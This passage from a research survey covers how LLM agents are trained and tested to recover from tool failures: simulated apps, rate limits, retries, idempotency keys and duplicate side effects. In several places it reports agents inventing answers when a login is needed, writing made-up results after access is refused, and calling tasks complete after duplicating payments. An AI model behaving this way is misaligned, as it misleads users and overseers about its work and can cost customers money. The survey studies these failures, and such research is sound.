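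The 8-billion-parameter model completed 16.0% of noisy delivery tasks when none of its practice runs had noise, 21.5% when at most half did, and 13.3% when all of them did.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, 2026) trained agents to recover from their own mistakes rather than from tool faults. When the agent made a wrong call, a second model wrote a realistic error message, and the agent practised several ways of continuing from there. On BFCL, the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B completed after making at least one error was 5.7 points higher than with standard reinforcement learning. On the retail tasks of TAU-Bench, which uses different tools, overall success rose from 39.1% to 51.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure recovery separately on TAU-Bench, so the agent may have made fewer errors rather than corrected more of them.

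None of these studies tested whether recovery learned in a simulator works on a live service. *ParaAgent* (2026) also trains agents with simulated rate limits and network failures, partly because live services are too unstable for training.

### General habits or one simulator's faults?

Whether recovery skills transfer depends on what the agent has learned. Checking a result before continuing should be useful almost anywhere, but expecting the third attempt to work is useful only if failures usually clear by then.

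Some of what agents learn is general. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a model 191 task records that each contained a failed tool call and asked for the next action. The model corrected the call 27.2% of the time before reinforcement learning on agent tasks and 41.4% afterwards. Recovery may still need its own training, because in *OpenForgeRL* (2026) it remained the agent's weakest skill even after general reinforcement learning improved it.

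Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents can learn persistence without practising on failed calls. They used domain randomisation, a technique from robotics, to train a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with typing errors, confusing tool names and misleading descriptions, but no failed tool calls. When calls failed in testing, the model's accuracy fell by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the same model trained on clean tasks. The model trained with randomisation gave up in about 240 tests instead of 380, while wrong calls rose only from 428 to about 462.

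Much of this improvement may come from avoiding the harm done by clean training. Before either kind of training, failed calls lowered the model's accuracy by 23.7 points, almost the same as after training on the noisy tasks. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained in a sandbox where tools always worked. The longer the model trained, the worse it became at trying something else after a tool returned an empty result.

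Retrying also succeeds unusually often in simulators. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, only the first call fails. In Bench2Robust, an unblocked tool never has more than two random faults in a row, so the third attempt always works. In one published example, the trained agent hit a rate limit, retried immediately and succeeded, though a real service might have kept refusing until the agent waited. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that training for persistence could make agents retry too much on real services.

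Their agent still outperformed the untrained model, however, when fault conditions differed from those in training. When the researchers cut the share of faulty calls from 40% to 5%, the trained agent with memory completed 62.2% of retail tasks, compared with 53.2% for the untrained model. When they allowed three faults in a row, its lead was 19.9 points. They did not repeat these tests without the memory, and the memory may account for much of the lead.

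Most of the memory's benefit also seems to come from its rules and list of replacement tools rather than its error estimates. In a test on all 1,339 retail tasks, including those used for training, the estimates alone raised success from 23.2% to 24.9%. The rules and list raised it to 33.7%, even with every estimate starting at the same neutral value. General rules such as "retry at least once" could move to another app unchanged, but someone would have to write a new list of replacement tools. The study did not test the rules and the list separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over.

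An agent can recover better without retrying more. On noisy retail tasks, the agent that Chen, Cai and colleagues trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per task, while an agent trained without it made 13.7. This is consistent with the first agent responding to faults more selectively.

Practice with one kind of failure may not help with another. Lv and colleagues added different disturbances to their training examples and tested each separately. A model trained with examples of unexpected feedback, such as a message that a tool had been replaced, lost 3.2 points instead of 45.3 when a tool redirected it, but it refused just 1.7% of impossible tasks. Training with examples of impossible tasks led the model to refuse 99.2% of them, but it lost 36.5 points when redirected. A simulator therefore needs to include both failures that an agent can work around and failures that should make it stop.

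Even a well-learned response may depend on how an error message is worded. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested agents with messages in the style of MCP servers, which connect agents to outside software through a common protocol. Agents recovered 6% of the time when a rate-limit message included only an instruction to wait, and 88% of the time when it also named the call to repeat. Bench2Robust uses the standard "Too Many Requests" message for its rate limits, so its results do not show whether the trained agent would respond as well to different wording.

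## What do simulated apps leave out, from rate limits to logins?

Simulated apps usually leave out logins, rate limits, slow networks and traffic from other users. Builders omit these on purpose because they make a live service hard to reset and score. But each also causes failures that need their own response, which an agent trained without them never practises.

### How developers build a simulated app

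In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe making 94 simulated web apps modelled on products such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. AI agents did most of the work. One agent researched the real product and wrote a specification, another wrote the code, and a third tried every button in a browser and reported any mismatches.

The resulting apps are small, with a median of about 5,700 lines of code and five kinds of record, such as channels or messages. Each app also has a few endpoints, which are addresses where a program can call one function of the app. The training program uses these to load a starting state, read the current state and reset everything.

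A scoring script uses the same endpoints. If the task is to rename a Slack channel to "engineering", the script fetches a list of differences between the app's starting state and its current one, then awards a quarter of the points if the channel has its new name. Each training run has its own copy of the data, so many agents can use one app at once without seeing each other's changes.

Other simulated apps offer only tools to call, with no pages to click. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 services with 809 tools, each service backed by a database. The same actions always produce the same result, which makes agents easy to compare. Engineers built the services from documentation and checked them with about 33,000 automated tests. Those tests can show that the code does what the engineers intended, but a real service may behave in ways that its documentation doesn't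 mention.

### Missing logins and outside services

Wang and colleagues removed sign-in, filled their apps with invented data, and replaced every call to an outside service with a change to the app's own data. They also replaced payments and notifications with stand-ins that always behave the same way. In such an app, the kettle refund would only mark the order as refunded.

The researchers also say that their apps lack network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. Elsewhere, they give logins and rate limits as reasons why real websites are unsuitable for training. A simulated app that reproduced every obstacle of the live service would lose much of its advantage for training, so these gaps are hard to avoid.

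The missing logins matter for recovery because an agent can't fix a login failure by waiting and retrying. On a live service, the harness usually authenticates with an access token, a kind of temporary password. When the token expires, the service refuses requests with the error code 401 until the harness gets a new token or the user signs in again. The code 403 usually means that the service recognises the caller but does not allow the action. A new token for the same account won't help, so the agent should normally stop and tell the user.

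Kaynar and colleagues found that agents sometimes make up an answer when a tool requires a login. An agent trained only in apps without logins gets no practice at handling this situation better.

Simulated apps can still be useful for training despite these omissions. Training on CUA-Gym raised the success rates of two Qwen3.5 models on a separate set of desktop tasks from 54.5% to 62.1% and from 62.2% to 72.6%. On copies of websites that the models had not trained on, success rates rose by 3.7 and 2.0 points. Both tests measured ordinary task success, not recovery from a failing service.

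Training can also teach habits that suit the simulated app better than the live one. The smaller model learned to send 1.4 to 1.9 actions per turn instead of one, probably because a limit on the number of turns rewarded speed. This change shortened its runs by 33% to 45%. The simulated web apps did not penalise bursts of activity, but a live service may respond to them by refusing requests. The risk is probably small for clicks and keystrokes, but larger for agents that call a service's tools directly.

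### Checking simulated apps against real accounts

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack for *CLAWSBENCH* and checked them against 169 pairs of requests and responses recorded from real accounts. They compared the responses field by field, including the type of each value, the form of empty results and the changes to stored data.

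The comparison exposed 11 recurring classes of bug, all of which were fixed before any agents were tested. The study also documented 65 quirks, or surprising behaviours, of the real services. Several of the bugs could have taught an agent the wrong way to recover. The last column of the table gives likely consequences, which the study did not measure.

| Simulated service before the fix | Real service | Likely consequence for recovery |
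|---|---|---|
| Returned the whole record after a change | Returns only a few fields | The agent can't confirm the change from the reply and has to fetch the record again |
| Returned an empty field with the value "null" | Leaves the field out | The agent may take a normal reply for a damaged one and retry |
| Stored a fixed value, such as a count | Calculates the value afresh | In the simulated app, the agent sees the old value and may repeat a repair that worked |
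| Changed the wrong things as a side effect | Follows its own rules for related changes | An undo that works in the simulated app may leave something behind |

The first row applies to the kettle refund. Suppose an agent has learned to check the refunded amount in the reply to its request. If the live service returns only an identifier, the agent may conclude that the refund failed and request another.

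Even this careful check covers only the content or effects of responses. None of its 11 classes concerns delays, refusals or heavy traffic. The recordings also don't cover every endpoint. Gmail has 33 recordings for 62 simulated endpoints, so at least 29 have none.

The simulated Slack supports 45 of the real service's 83 functions, and the simulated Drive supports 41 of 57. An agent that looks for another way to do a task after a call fails therefore has fewer options than it would on the live service, and could fail in the simulated app where it would succeed in production.

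Agents given full instructions in ClawsBench's simulated apps mostly practise correcting their own requests, and rarely have to wait for a service or work around it. They averaged 1.46 malformed requests per run, but only 0.16 permission errors and 0.01 closed connections. Li, Choe and colleagues list no rate limits among the errors they counted.

### How rate limits work

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller may make in a given time. With a fixed quota, the service counts requests and resets the count at set times. A caller allowed 100 requests a minute might use them all in the first ten seconds and then have to wait fifty seconds.

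A token bucket is more flexible. The bucket holds up to B tokens, each request uses one, and the service adds r new tokens per second until the bucket is full. Over t seconds, the service accepts at most

B + r × t

requests. If B is 20 and r is 5, a caller can send 20 requests at once and then continue at five per second. After emptying the bucket, it has to wait only a fifth of a second for the next token.

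Under either system, a service typically refuses excess requests with the code 429, "Too Many Requests". The agent can't tell from the code alone whether to wait a fifth of a second or fifty seconds. Some services add a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to try again. Headers are separate from the main text of a response, so the model doesn't see this information if the harness passes on only the text.

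Without a stated waiting time, the standard approach is exponential backoff with jitter. The caller waits longer after each failure and chooses the exact delay at random. In one common version, the wait before retry n, counting from zero, is a random number between 0 and

min(c, b × 2ⁿ)

where b is the starting delay and c is the longest delay allowed. If b is one second and c is sixty, the waits are at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60 seconds. The randomness, or jitter, prevents callers that failed together from all retrying together.

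Harnesses do not always increase retry delays exponentially, even when their developers say they do. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the delays between its failed calls to language models as exponential, but its formula multiplies a random delay of two to four seconds by the attempt number, so the delays grow linearly. By the fifth attempt, the delay is 10 to 20 seconds, whereas doubling it each time would give 32 to 64.

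### Many agents sharing one quota

Immediate retries can turn a short refusal into a long outage. Suppose a company runs 50 agents on one account, and the service allows that account 100 requests in any 60 seconds. Like some real services, it counts refused requests toward the limit. If each agent sends three requests at 9:00, the service accepts 100 of the 150 and refuses 50.

If the agents wait a full minute before retrying, the quota is available again and the remaining 50 requests succeed. If they retry every second, the service receives 50 requests a second, or 3,000 a minute. The count never falls below 100, so the service refuses every request as long as the agents keep retrying.

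A single agent that retries twice a second is enough to cause this, because it sends 120 requests a minute and uses up the whole quota. The other 49 agents wait until 9:01 to retry, and the service still rejects their requests.

Using the same wait before every retry can also cause trouble when there are many requests. If the service had refused 250 requests, resending them all at 9:01 would have immediately exceeded the quota. Jitter, which randomly varies the wait, would have spread them over several minutes.

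The outcome also depends on the type of limit. If the limit is a token bucket that holds 100 tokens, refills at 100 tokens a minute and doesn't count refused requests, the remaining 50 requests would all succeed within about 30 seconds. Retrying every second would waste roughly 700 calls but would not prolong the outage.

A single injected 429 can't show any of this, because the error doesn't depend on how many requests the agent has sent. In ClawEnvKit, the injector affects a random 25% of calls. Of these, 35% return a 429, 35% return a server error, and 30% succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. An immediate retry therefore has an 82.5% chance of avoiding an error (1 − 0.25 × 0.7), the same as a retry a minute later.

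Waiting can even lower an agent's score. ClawEnvKit stops each task after 300 seconds, so an agent that waits out a one-minute quota uses a fifth of its time and gains nothing. In ReliabilityBench, Aayush Gupta found that agents tended to abandon rate-limited tasks. Agents that learn to keep trying despite injected rate limits may do better in the benchmark but still flood a live service with requests.

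A developer could quite easily add a working token-bucket rate limiter to a simulated app. Reproducing shared traffic would be harder because the agents would have to draw on a common quota, and CUA-Gym and similar systems deliberately isolate each run so that its results don't depend on the others.

### The same error, delivered differently

Even a perfect copy of a service's errors might not produce the same recovery, because the harness also determines where in the conversation an error appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

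Harnesses normally return an error as a tool result. When errors arrived this way, five of the first six models tested retried after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time, although retrying was the right response. The researchers then removed the failed call from the history and described the failure in a note in the user's message. With this change, the same five models responded correctly almost every time to errors that they could fix by retrying or changing the request.

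However, with the failed call removed, Llama 3.1 8B no longer stopped after errors it could not fix, such as a denied permission. It kept calling tools in 60 of 60 cases, even when the note included an instruction not to call any tool again. When a new user message followed the failed call instead, it stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, showed the same weakness. After errors that it could not fix, it stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool result, in 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the note followed the call in a new user message. The note's wording was identical, so the difference between 2% and 100% came from its position and from what remained in the history. Most other models were much less sensitive to these changes.

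Woo and colleagues then built the better format into the software that runs the models. This change raised success on ToolMaze's loud failures by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's benchmark. The software also added a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should work, so the ToolMaze gains do not come from the format alone. The advice was correct for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud errors, so better recognition of errors might have raised success further.

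The change also affected what agents told users. In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the new format, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent using one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 33%. With the other model, it did each in 50% of runs.

The researchers warn that their advice to retry is safe only when repeating a call does no harm.

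The way errors are reported to an agent can easily change between training and production. In CUA-Gym, the harness reports a badly written tool call in a new user message but returns a failed action as an ordinary response. Production harnesses handle failures in other ways. According to Woo and colleagues, one plugin for Google's agent kit retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance, while OpenAI's kit turns the failure into a message for the model. An agent could therefore recover well in a simulated app and badly on the live service, even if both returned the same error.

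The study tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may be less sensitive to delivery. But the harness affects strong models in other ways. In MultiVerse tasks where agents had to ask the user for missing information, switching from a simple loop to a harness called OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 10.3 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7.

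### Are simulated services good enough?

Li, Li and colleagues argue that simulated services are a sufficient proxy for real ones, mainly because the interface determines which skills an agent needs. If a simulated Gmail accepts the same requests and returns the same kinds of response as the real one, an agent that can send an email in the simulation can also send one in Gmail. They concede that the simulations leave out logins and changes to real services, but say that neither affects the core skill of using tools.

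The argument is reasonable for choosing a tool and filling in its parameters, but weaker for recovery, which often depends on what happens behind the interface. For example, two services can accept the same refund request but have different rate limits.

Simulated interfaces may also differ from the real ones. ClawEnvKit can create simulated services on request, and its instructions call for a simplified server with four to seven endpoints, whereas ClawsBench counts 67 functions in the real Gmail interface. The 11 classes of bug in ClawsBench also show how easily a simulated service's responses can differ from the real ones until someone compares them.

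Li, Li and colleagues inspected 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, to check whether the scorer had marked down any correct solutions.

| Cause of the low score | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter name | 43 |
| No retry after an injected 429 | 5 |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 4 |
| Correct solution marked as wrong | 0 |

This is good evidence that low scores in such runs reflect real mistakes by the agent in the simulated app. It doesn't show whether agents also received high scores they didn't deserve, which are the greater risk for a company about to deploy one. The researchers did not run the same agents on live services, which they would have needed to do to find those undeserved scores. They warn that an agent may learn to exploit the predictability of simulated responses and then fail on real ones.

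The paper also reports that scores on its full benchmark of 1,040 tasks differ by less than 2% from scores on a smaller version with 104. Both versions use the same simulated services, so agreement between them cannot show that either matches a live service. The agreement is also weaker than the paper claims, since MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full benchmark and 51.4 on the small one.

ClawEnvKit's separate measure of recovery is even less informative. It counts an injected error as recovered if the same action succeeds within the next five logged calls. Every model and every harness scored 100.0%, despite the five inspected runs in which the agent never retried after a 429. Because the scores are all the same, they can't predict which agent will recover better in production.

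Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using live services. Woo and colleagues note that MCP-Atlas runs tasks on production servers, where agents meet real rate limits and mismatched data formats. But live failures are harder to interpret. In their comparison of benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that MCP-Atlas does not separate agents' mistakes from infrastructure interruptions. A low score could mean that an agent recovers badly, or only that the infrastructure was interrupted during its run.

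## What happens when a call fails after it has taken effect?

If a call takes effect but its acknowledgement is lost, as in the kettle example, it is a partial failure. An agent that retries the call may repeat the change. Sah and colleagues, who built UndoBench to study such failures, give the example of an agent renewing a subscription for $1,200. The table shows a similar renewal for a customer who starts with $5,000.

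| Event | Customer's balance | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the renewal | $5,000 | Nothing yet |
| The payment service takes $1,200 | $3,800 | Nothing yet |
| The connection drops before the confirmation arrives | $3,800 | A timeout |
| The agent retries, and the service takes another $1,200 | $2,600 | Nothing yet |
| The second confirmation arrives | $2,600 | A successful renewal |

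If an agent retries a call that has already taken effect, it can duplicate the change. The retry looks like a good recovery to the agent, so it is unlikely to report a problem. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services that logs every change. In the main experiment, agents duplicated a change in 1,279 runs, and in 90% of those they reported the task as completed.

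### Before, during and after the change

A timeout can leave the renewal in several different states:

- **Before the change:** the request never reached the service. The balance is $5,000, and the agent should retry.
- **During the change:** the service took the money but did not extend the subscription. The balance is $3,800, and the agent should finish the missing step or refund the charge.
- **After the change:** the service did everything, and only the confirmation disappeared. The balance is $3,800, and the agent should do nothing more.

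The request may also still be in progress. The balance is then $5,000 when the agent looks and $3,800 a minute later.

The harness detects only that no reply came, so it can return the same timeout message whether or not the request took effect. Li tested whether agents could distinguish the two cases by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in that respect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% of pairs run under identical conditions, so there was no sign that the agents could tell the cases apart.

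Stripe rejects invalid parameters, invalid credentials and excess requests before it starts an operation, so these errors, unlike a timeout, mean that nothing has changed. But it tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown after a 500 server error. Models seem to overlook this uncertainty more often after a 500 error than after a timeout. When a change had taken effect, the six strongest models in Limbo duplicated it in 0.5% of runs after a timeout and 8% after a 500 error. For two weaker models, the figures were 18% and 47%.

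Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, propose a rule for deciding when a retry is justified. Either the service must guarantee that a repeat has no further effect, or the agent must have proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. Failing to find the charge in a list is not proof, since the request may still be running or the list may be out of date. Applied to the renewal, their analysis gives the following number of charges for each response:

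| Agent's response | Request never ran | Request still running | Charge made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Declare the renewal complete | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry with a new key is a mistake even when it happens to work, and such lucky retries can inflate a benchmark score. In one condition of RetryBench, 11 of 41 correct outcomes came from unjustified retries that succeeded only because the original request had never run.

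### Checking before retrying

After a payment call fails, an agent can check whether the charge went through before sending another request. This works only if the service lets the agent read the relevant records and those records are up to date.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into the harness. After an ambiguous error, the harness waits and then runs a read-only test. It reports success if the test returns true, resends the request if it returns false, and waits to check again if it returns unknown. The test has to cover the whole result. For the renewal, it should confirm both the amount and the new end date, since the charge might go through without the extension. Developers therefore have to write a test for each kind of task. In two simulated tasks with a Gemini Flash-Lite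 model, this method reduced duplicates and kept task success about the same.

Even without such help, the strongest models in Limbo usually checked whether a call had taken effect before retrying it, which explains their 0.5% duplicate rate after a lost acknowledgement. They had been instructed to perform every action exactly once. But when the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and retried. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

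Li proves that checking alone can't always prevent this. Suppose an agent always completes the renewal within ten minutes if the first request never ran. To do so, it must resend the request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead slow and takes effect after an hour, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same answer as if it had never run, so the agent still resends it and the customer pays twice. The agent can rule out a double payment only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before resending.

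Waiting works well if the longest delay is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking made exactly one change in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Agents can also ask a person, which sometimes prevents more duplicates than checking records. When a service offered no way to read its records, the strongest models asked a simulated operator in 87% of runs where the change had taken effect, and duplicates occurred in 13%. When reliable records were available, the models checked those instead, and the duplicate rate for unprotected actions was 28%. Agents can become less cautious when they expect automatic checks. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any repeat, it asked the operator in 3% of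 runs with slow requests, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The harness couldn't detect the slow requests either.

### Idempotency keys

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, once an operation starts in version 1 of the company's API, the server saves the status code and text of its reply under the request's idempotency key. If the agent repeats the renewal request with the same key, the server returns the saved reply and charges nothing more, so the balance stays at $3,800. If the repeated request has different parameters, the server returns an error. If the first request is still running, the server reports a conflict, and the agent should wait and try again with the same key.

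A key prevents duplicates but does not always show whether the call succeeded. If the saved reply is a 500 error, version 1 will return that error on every retry, so the agent still has to look up the renewal. Version 2 instead tries to finish the failed work when it receives the repeated request. An agent that learned to handle one version would need to behave differently with the other, even though both accept keys.

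*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested both whether a harness prevents duplicates and whether it can determine what happened after a crash. The tests replayed recorded model responses through several versions of the harness, so they measured the harness rather than the models' judgement. With every safeguard on, 200 crashes and repeated requests produced no duplicates, while each simpler version produced 117. Turning off the step that checks the service after a crash still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed change, the harness could not determine whether the change had been made. The full set of safeguards also cut actions processed per second to about one-seventh.

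Many services don't support idempotency keys for every operation. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists card payments and subscription billing among the requests that accept them, and the payments company Adyen accepts them on requests that create or change something. But an agent may have to send emails or create support tickets through services that ignore keys. The tool protocol MCP lets developers label a tool as safe to repeat, but according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, this label is only a hint, and many servers don't provide it.

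Agents readily use keys when they are available. Li modified Limbo so that every action that could cause a duplicate accepted a key. Without further help, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents must also reuse the same key when they retry. Among retries of slow requests, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 whose first attempt had no key did. In the remaining two, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both caused duplicates.

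Small changes in wording can lead a model to choose the wrong key. RetryBench gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and an extra, invalid one. Luna retried with the original in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labeled the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the original key every time. A harness can avoid the problem by storing the original key and attaching it to every retry.

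### Compensation

Idempotency keys protect one request at a time, but many business tasks involve several. A renewal might charge a card through one service, extend access through another and send a receipt through a third. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes a way to coordinate such tasks. Each service completes its own step, and if a later step fails, new actions called compensating transactions offset the steps already completed. For example, if the card is charged but the subscription can't be extended, a compensating transaction refunds the $1,200.

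Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that compensation takes more than restoring an old copy of the data, which could erase changes other users have made since. The system has to record what each step did and how to offset it. The services must offer the necessary actions, and business rules may limit them. For example, a cancelled flight may earn only a partial refund. Compensation can also fail partway, so a refund, like a charge, must be safe to repeat. Microsoft advises leaving irreversible steps until last and asking a person to decide when the stakes are high or the situation is unclear.

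Even if an agent can reverse a call, it still needs to find out whether the call took effect. For example, it can't know whether to refund a charge without knowing whether the charge went through. A refund also doesn't erase every effect of a duplicate charge, which may already have overdrawn the customer's account. Limbo therefore counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it.

Some actions have no suitable reversal. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, but they acknowledge that tools without a compensating action can leave unresolved effects. Sah and colleagues note that typical agent harnesses provide neither transactions nor compensating actions, and instead retry the call or pass the error to the model.

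### UndoBench's main results

UndoBench has 36 workflows in eight areas: cloud services, customer records, databases, code storage, messaging, payments, file storage and support tickets. Its services are local imitations, including mock versions of Stripe and Amazon's cloud. Sah and colleagues reserved 12 workflows for the main test. They ran them with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in two harnesses, with three recovery methods and 20 random seeds:

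12 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 pairs of runs

Each pair of runs had one without a fault and one in which a change took effect but its confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.54% of the runs without a fault, but their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. The two harnesses differed by only half a point.

The first method, naive retry, repeats a failed call up to three times, whatever the error. The second adds an idempotency key to every call that changes something. The third keeps a local log of calls but can't inspect the service or reverse a change.

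| Recovery method | Conditional recovery rate | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Local log | 43.89% | 51.67% |

With keys, the three workflows whose services supported them recovered fully. The conditional recovery rate rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for an international transfer. The third workflow, which sent notifications to other systems, was already at 100% with naive retry. Three more workflows had other protection against duplicates, such as a database that rejected a second copy of the same change. In the other six workflows, the services ignored the keys, and these workflows produced all the remaining duplicates.

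Overall, keys raised the conditional recovery rate by 10.72 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 24.23 points, and the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 1.00. The benchmark has only 12 independent workflows, and repeating each one with 20 seeds can't show what would happen on different ones. All 86 additional recoveries came from three workflows: 48 from the renewal, 28 from the transfer and 10 from a database change. Sah and colleagues caution that the database's own protection, rather than the keys, may explain those last 10. Keys appear to work very well where the server supports them, so their average benefit depends on how many servers do.

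### Commercial models and other kinds of failure

Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79.20% of fault-free runs, but their conditional recovery rate was 21.48% with naive retry and 33.20% with keys. The difference between the two again fell just short of statistical significance after correction (p = 0.0528). With naive retry, Gemini produced duplicates in 65.62% of runs and GLM in 51.25%.

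UndoBench's naive-retry results probably reflect the retry rule more than the models' own judgement about when to retry. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also tested in Limbo, where it could check records before acting, and it duplicated changes in 14% of the runs in which an immediate check could have revealed what had happened. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough. Limbo provides more direct evidence that automatic retries can be harmful, since adding them to the harness lowered the share of runs with exactly the right changes from 72% to 50%. But automatic retries helped in AgentFaultBench, because a rate limit refuses a request before it takes effect.

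Sah and colleagues then moved the fault to different points in the operation. The table shows conditional recovery rates for the two commercial models on four workflows that involve several changes. It includes a fourth method, added after the main study, that checks the service before retrying.

| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
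| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local log | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check before retrying | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

The choice of method made almost no difference when a failure came before a change, because retrying was safe, but checking helped considerably when the failure came after one. Failures during a change were the hardest to recover from, since a key for each call can't repair a half-finished sequence of calls. Even with checking, the agent recovered in only one of the four workflows, where it could see that a new cloud service already existed and continue from there. In the code-storage workflow, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further changes, so the agent needed a way to repair the damage as well as see it.

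In a final experiment, Sah and colleagues added support for keys to all 12 services. Conditional recovery after a lost acknowledgement rose from 33.20% to 97.24% with the same two commercial models, and there were no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model's service returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had called any tool. For this kind of fault, the server's design mattered far more than the agent's recovery skill.

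### Could a simulator teach agents to retry unsafely?

An agent may learn a habit in a simulator that makes its recovery worse in production, a problem researchers call negative transfer. The risk described here is inferred from how some simulators work, not measured. In Bench2Robust, for example, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues simulated only timeouts in which the call had not taken effect, so training can reward an agent for retrying a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through.

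Let q be the share of timeouts in which the request had already taken effect, and r the share after which the agent retries without a key or a check. The share of timeouts that lead to a duplicate is then

q × r

In such a simulator, timed-out calls never take effect (q = 0), so the agent can retry all of them (r = 100%) without causing duplicates. Suppose that in production 30% of timed-out calls have taken effect (q = 30%), and that training raises the retry rate r from 40% to 90%. Out of 1,000 timeouts on $1,200 renewals, duplicate charges would rise from 120 ($144,000) to 270 ($324,000). The agent would also complete 630 of the 700 renewals that had not gone through, up from 280, so a company that counted only active subscriptions would see an improvement and miss the extra duplicate charges.

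Many other tests would also miss this harm. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) examined 16 models and flagged runs in which the agent repeated a change that had already taken effect or failed to retry one that had not. Half of the flagged runs still passed the task's own test.

The risk is probably greatest for weaker models. When Li removed the instruction to perform every action exactly once, duplicates that a check could have prevented rose from 29% to 51% of runs for the weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% for the strongest. This suggests that the weaker models' caution depends more on their instructions, and training might reduce it more easily. Most recovery-training experiments have used small models. However, retrying more often does no harm if the harness attaches the same key to each retry and the service uses it to avoid repeating the action.

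Training only on calls that took effect but whose acknowledgement was lost could teach an agent not to retry when it should. In an additional UndoBench test, the checking method didn't retry when it couldn't determine the outcome. It recovered in every run that the agent could complete without a fault, but only because the change had always taken effect. If the request had never run, not retrying would have left the work undone.

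A safer simulator would return the same timeout whether or not the call had taken effect, and would penalise duplicate changes as well as missing ones. Limbo and RetryBench already test agents on such cases, but neither study trained agents on them. It is unknown whether such training would teach agents to check whether a call took effect before retrying, or only make them reluctant to retry.

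## What happens when side effects are hidden or delayed?

A call can succeed and still cause damage. In business software, one change often triggers others that don't appear in the call's confirmation, and some of them happen hours later. The agent receives no error, so it has to discover the problem before it can recover.

### Why a company's software is hard to predict

Business software keeps its records in linked tables. An order links to a customer record, which links to an account manager, a contract and support tickets. A large installation can have thousands of tables, far more than an agent can read.

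Companies then add their own automation. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds in ServiceNow, software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. A business rule makes an immediate change when a record changes, such as filling in one field from another. A workflow carries out several steps, sometimes across several systems. Either kind can trigger more rules and workflows. In one example, a single update produced 88 logged changes in four tables.

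Each save in Salesforce starts a fixed sequence of events on the server, which includes assigning the record and updating totals on related records, according to Salesforce's *Triggers and Order of Execution*. An older version of the guide lists emails, queued jobs and some automated flows that start only after the save is final. An agent that checks its work immediately after saving may therefore miss these later effects.

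### How one assignment can undo another

Gupta and colleagues built their benchmark on a ServiceNow developer instance, which runs the vendor's real software on invented data. It has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In their main example, a company forbids giving equipment to anyone whose clearance is below the level that the equipment requires. Two workflows run in the background:

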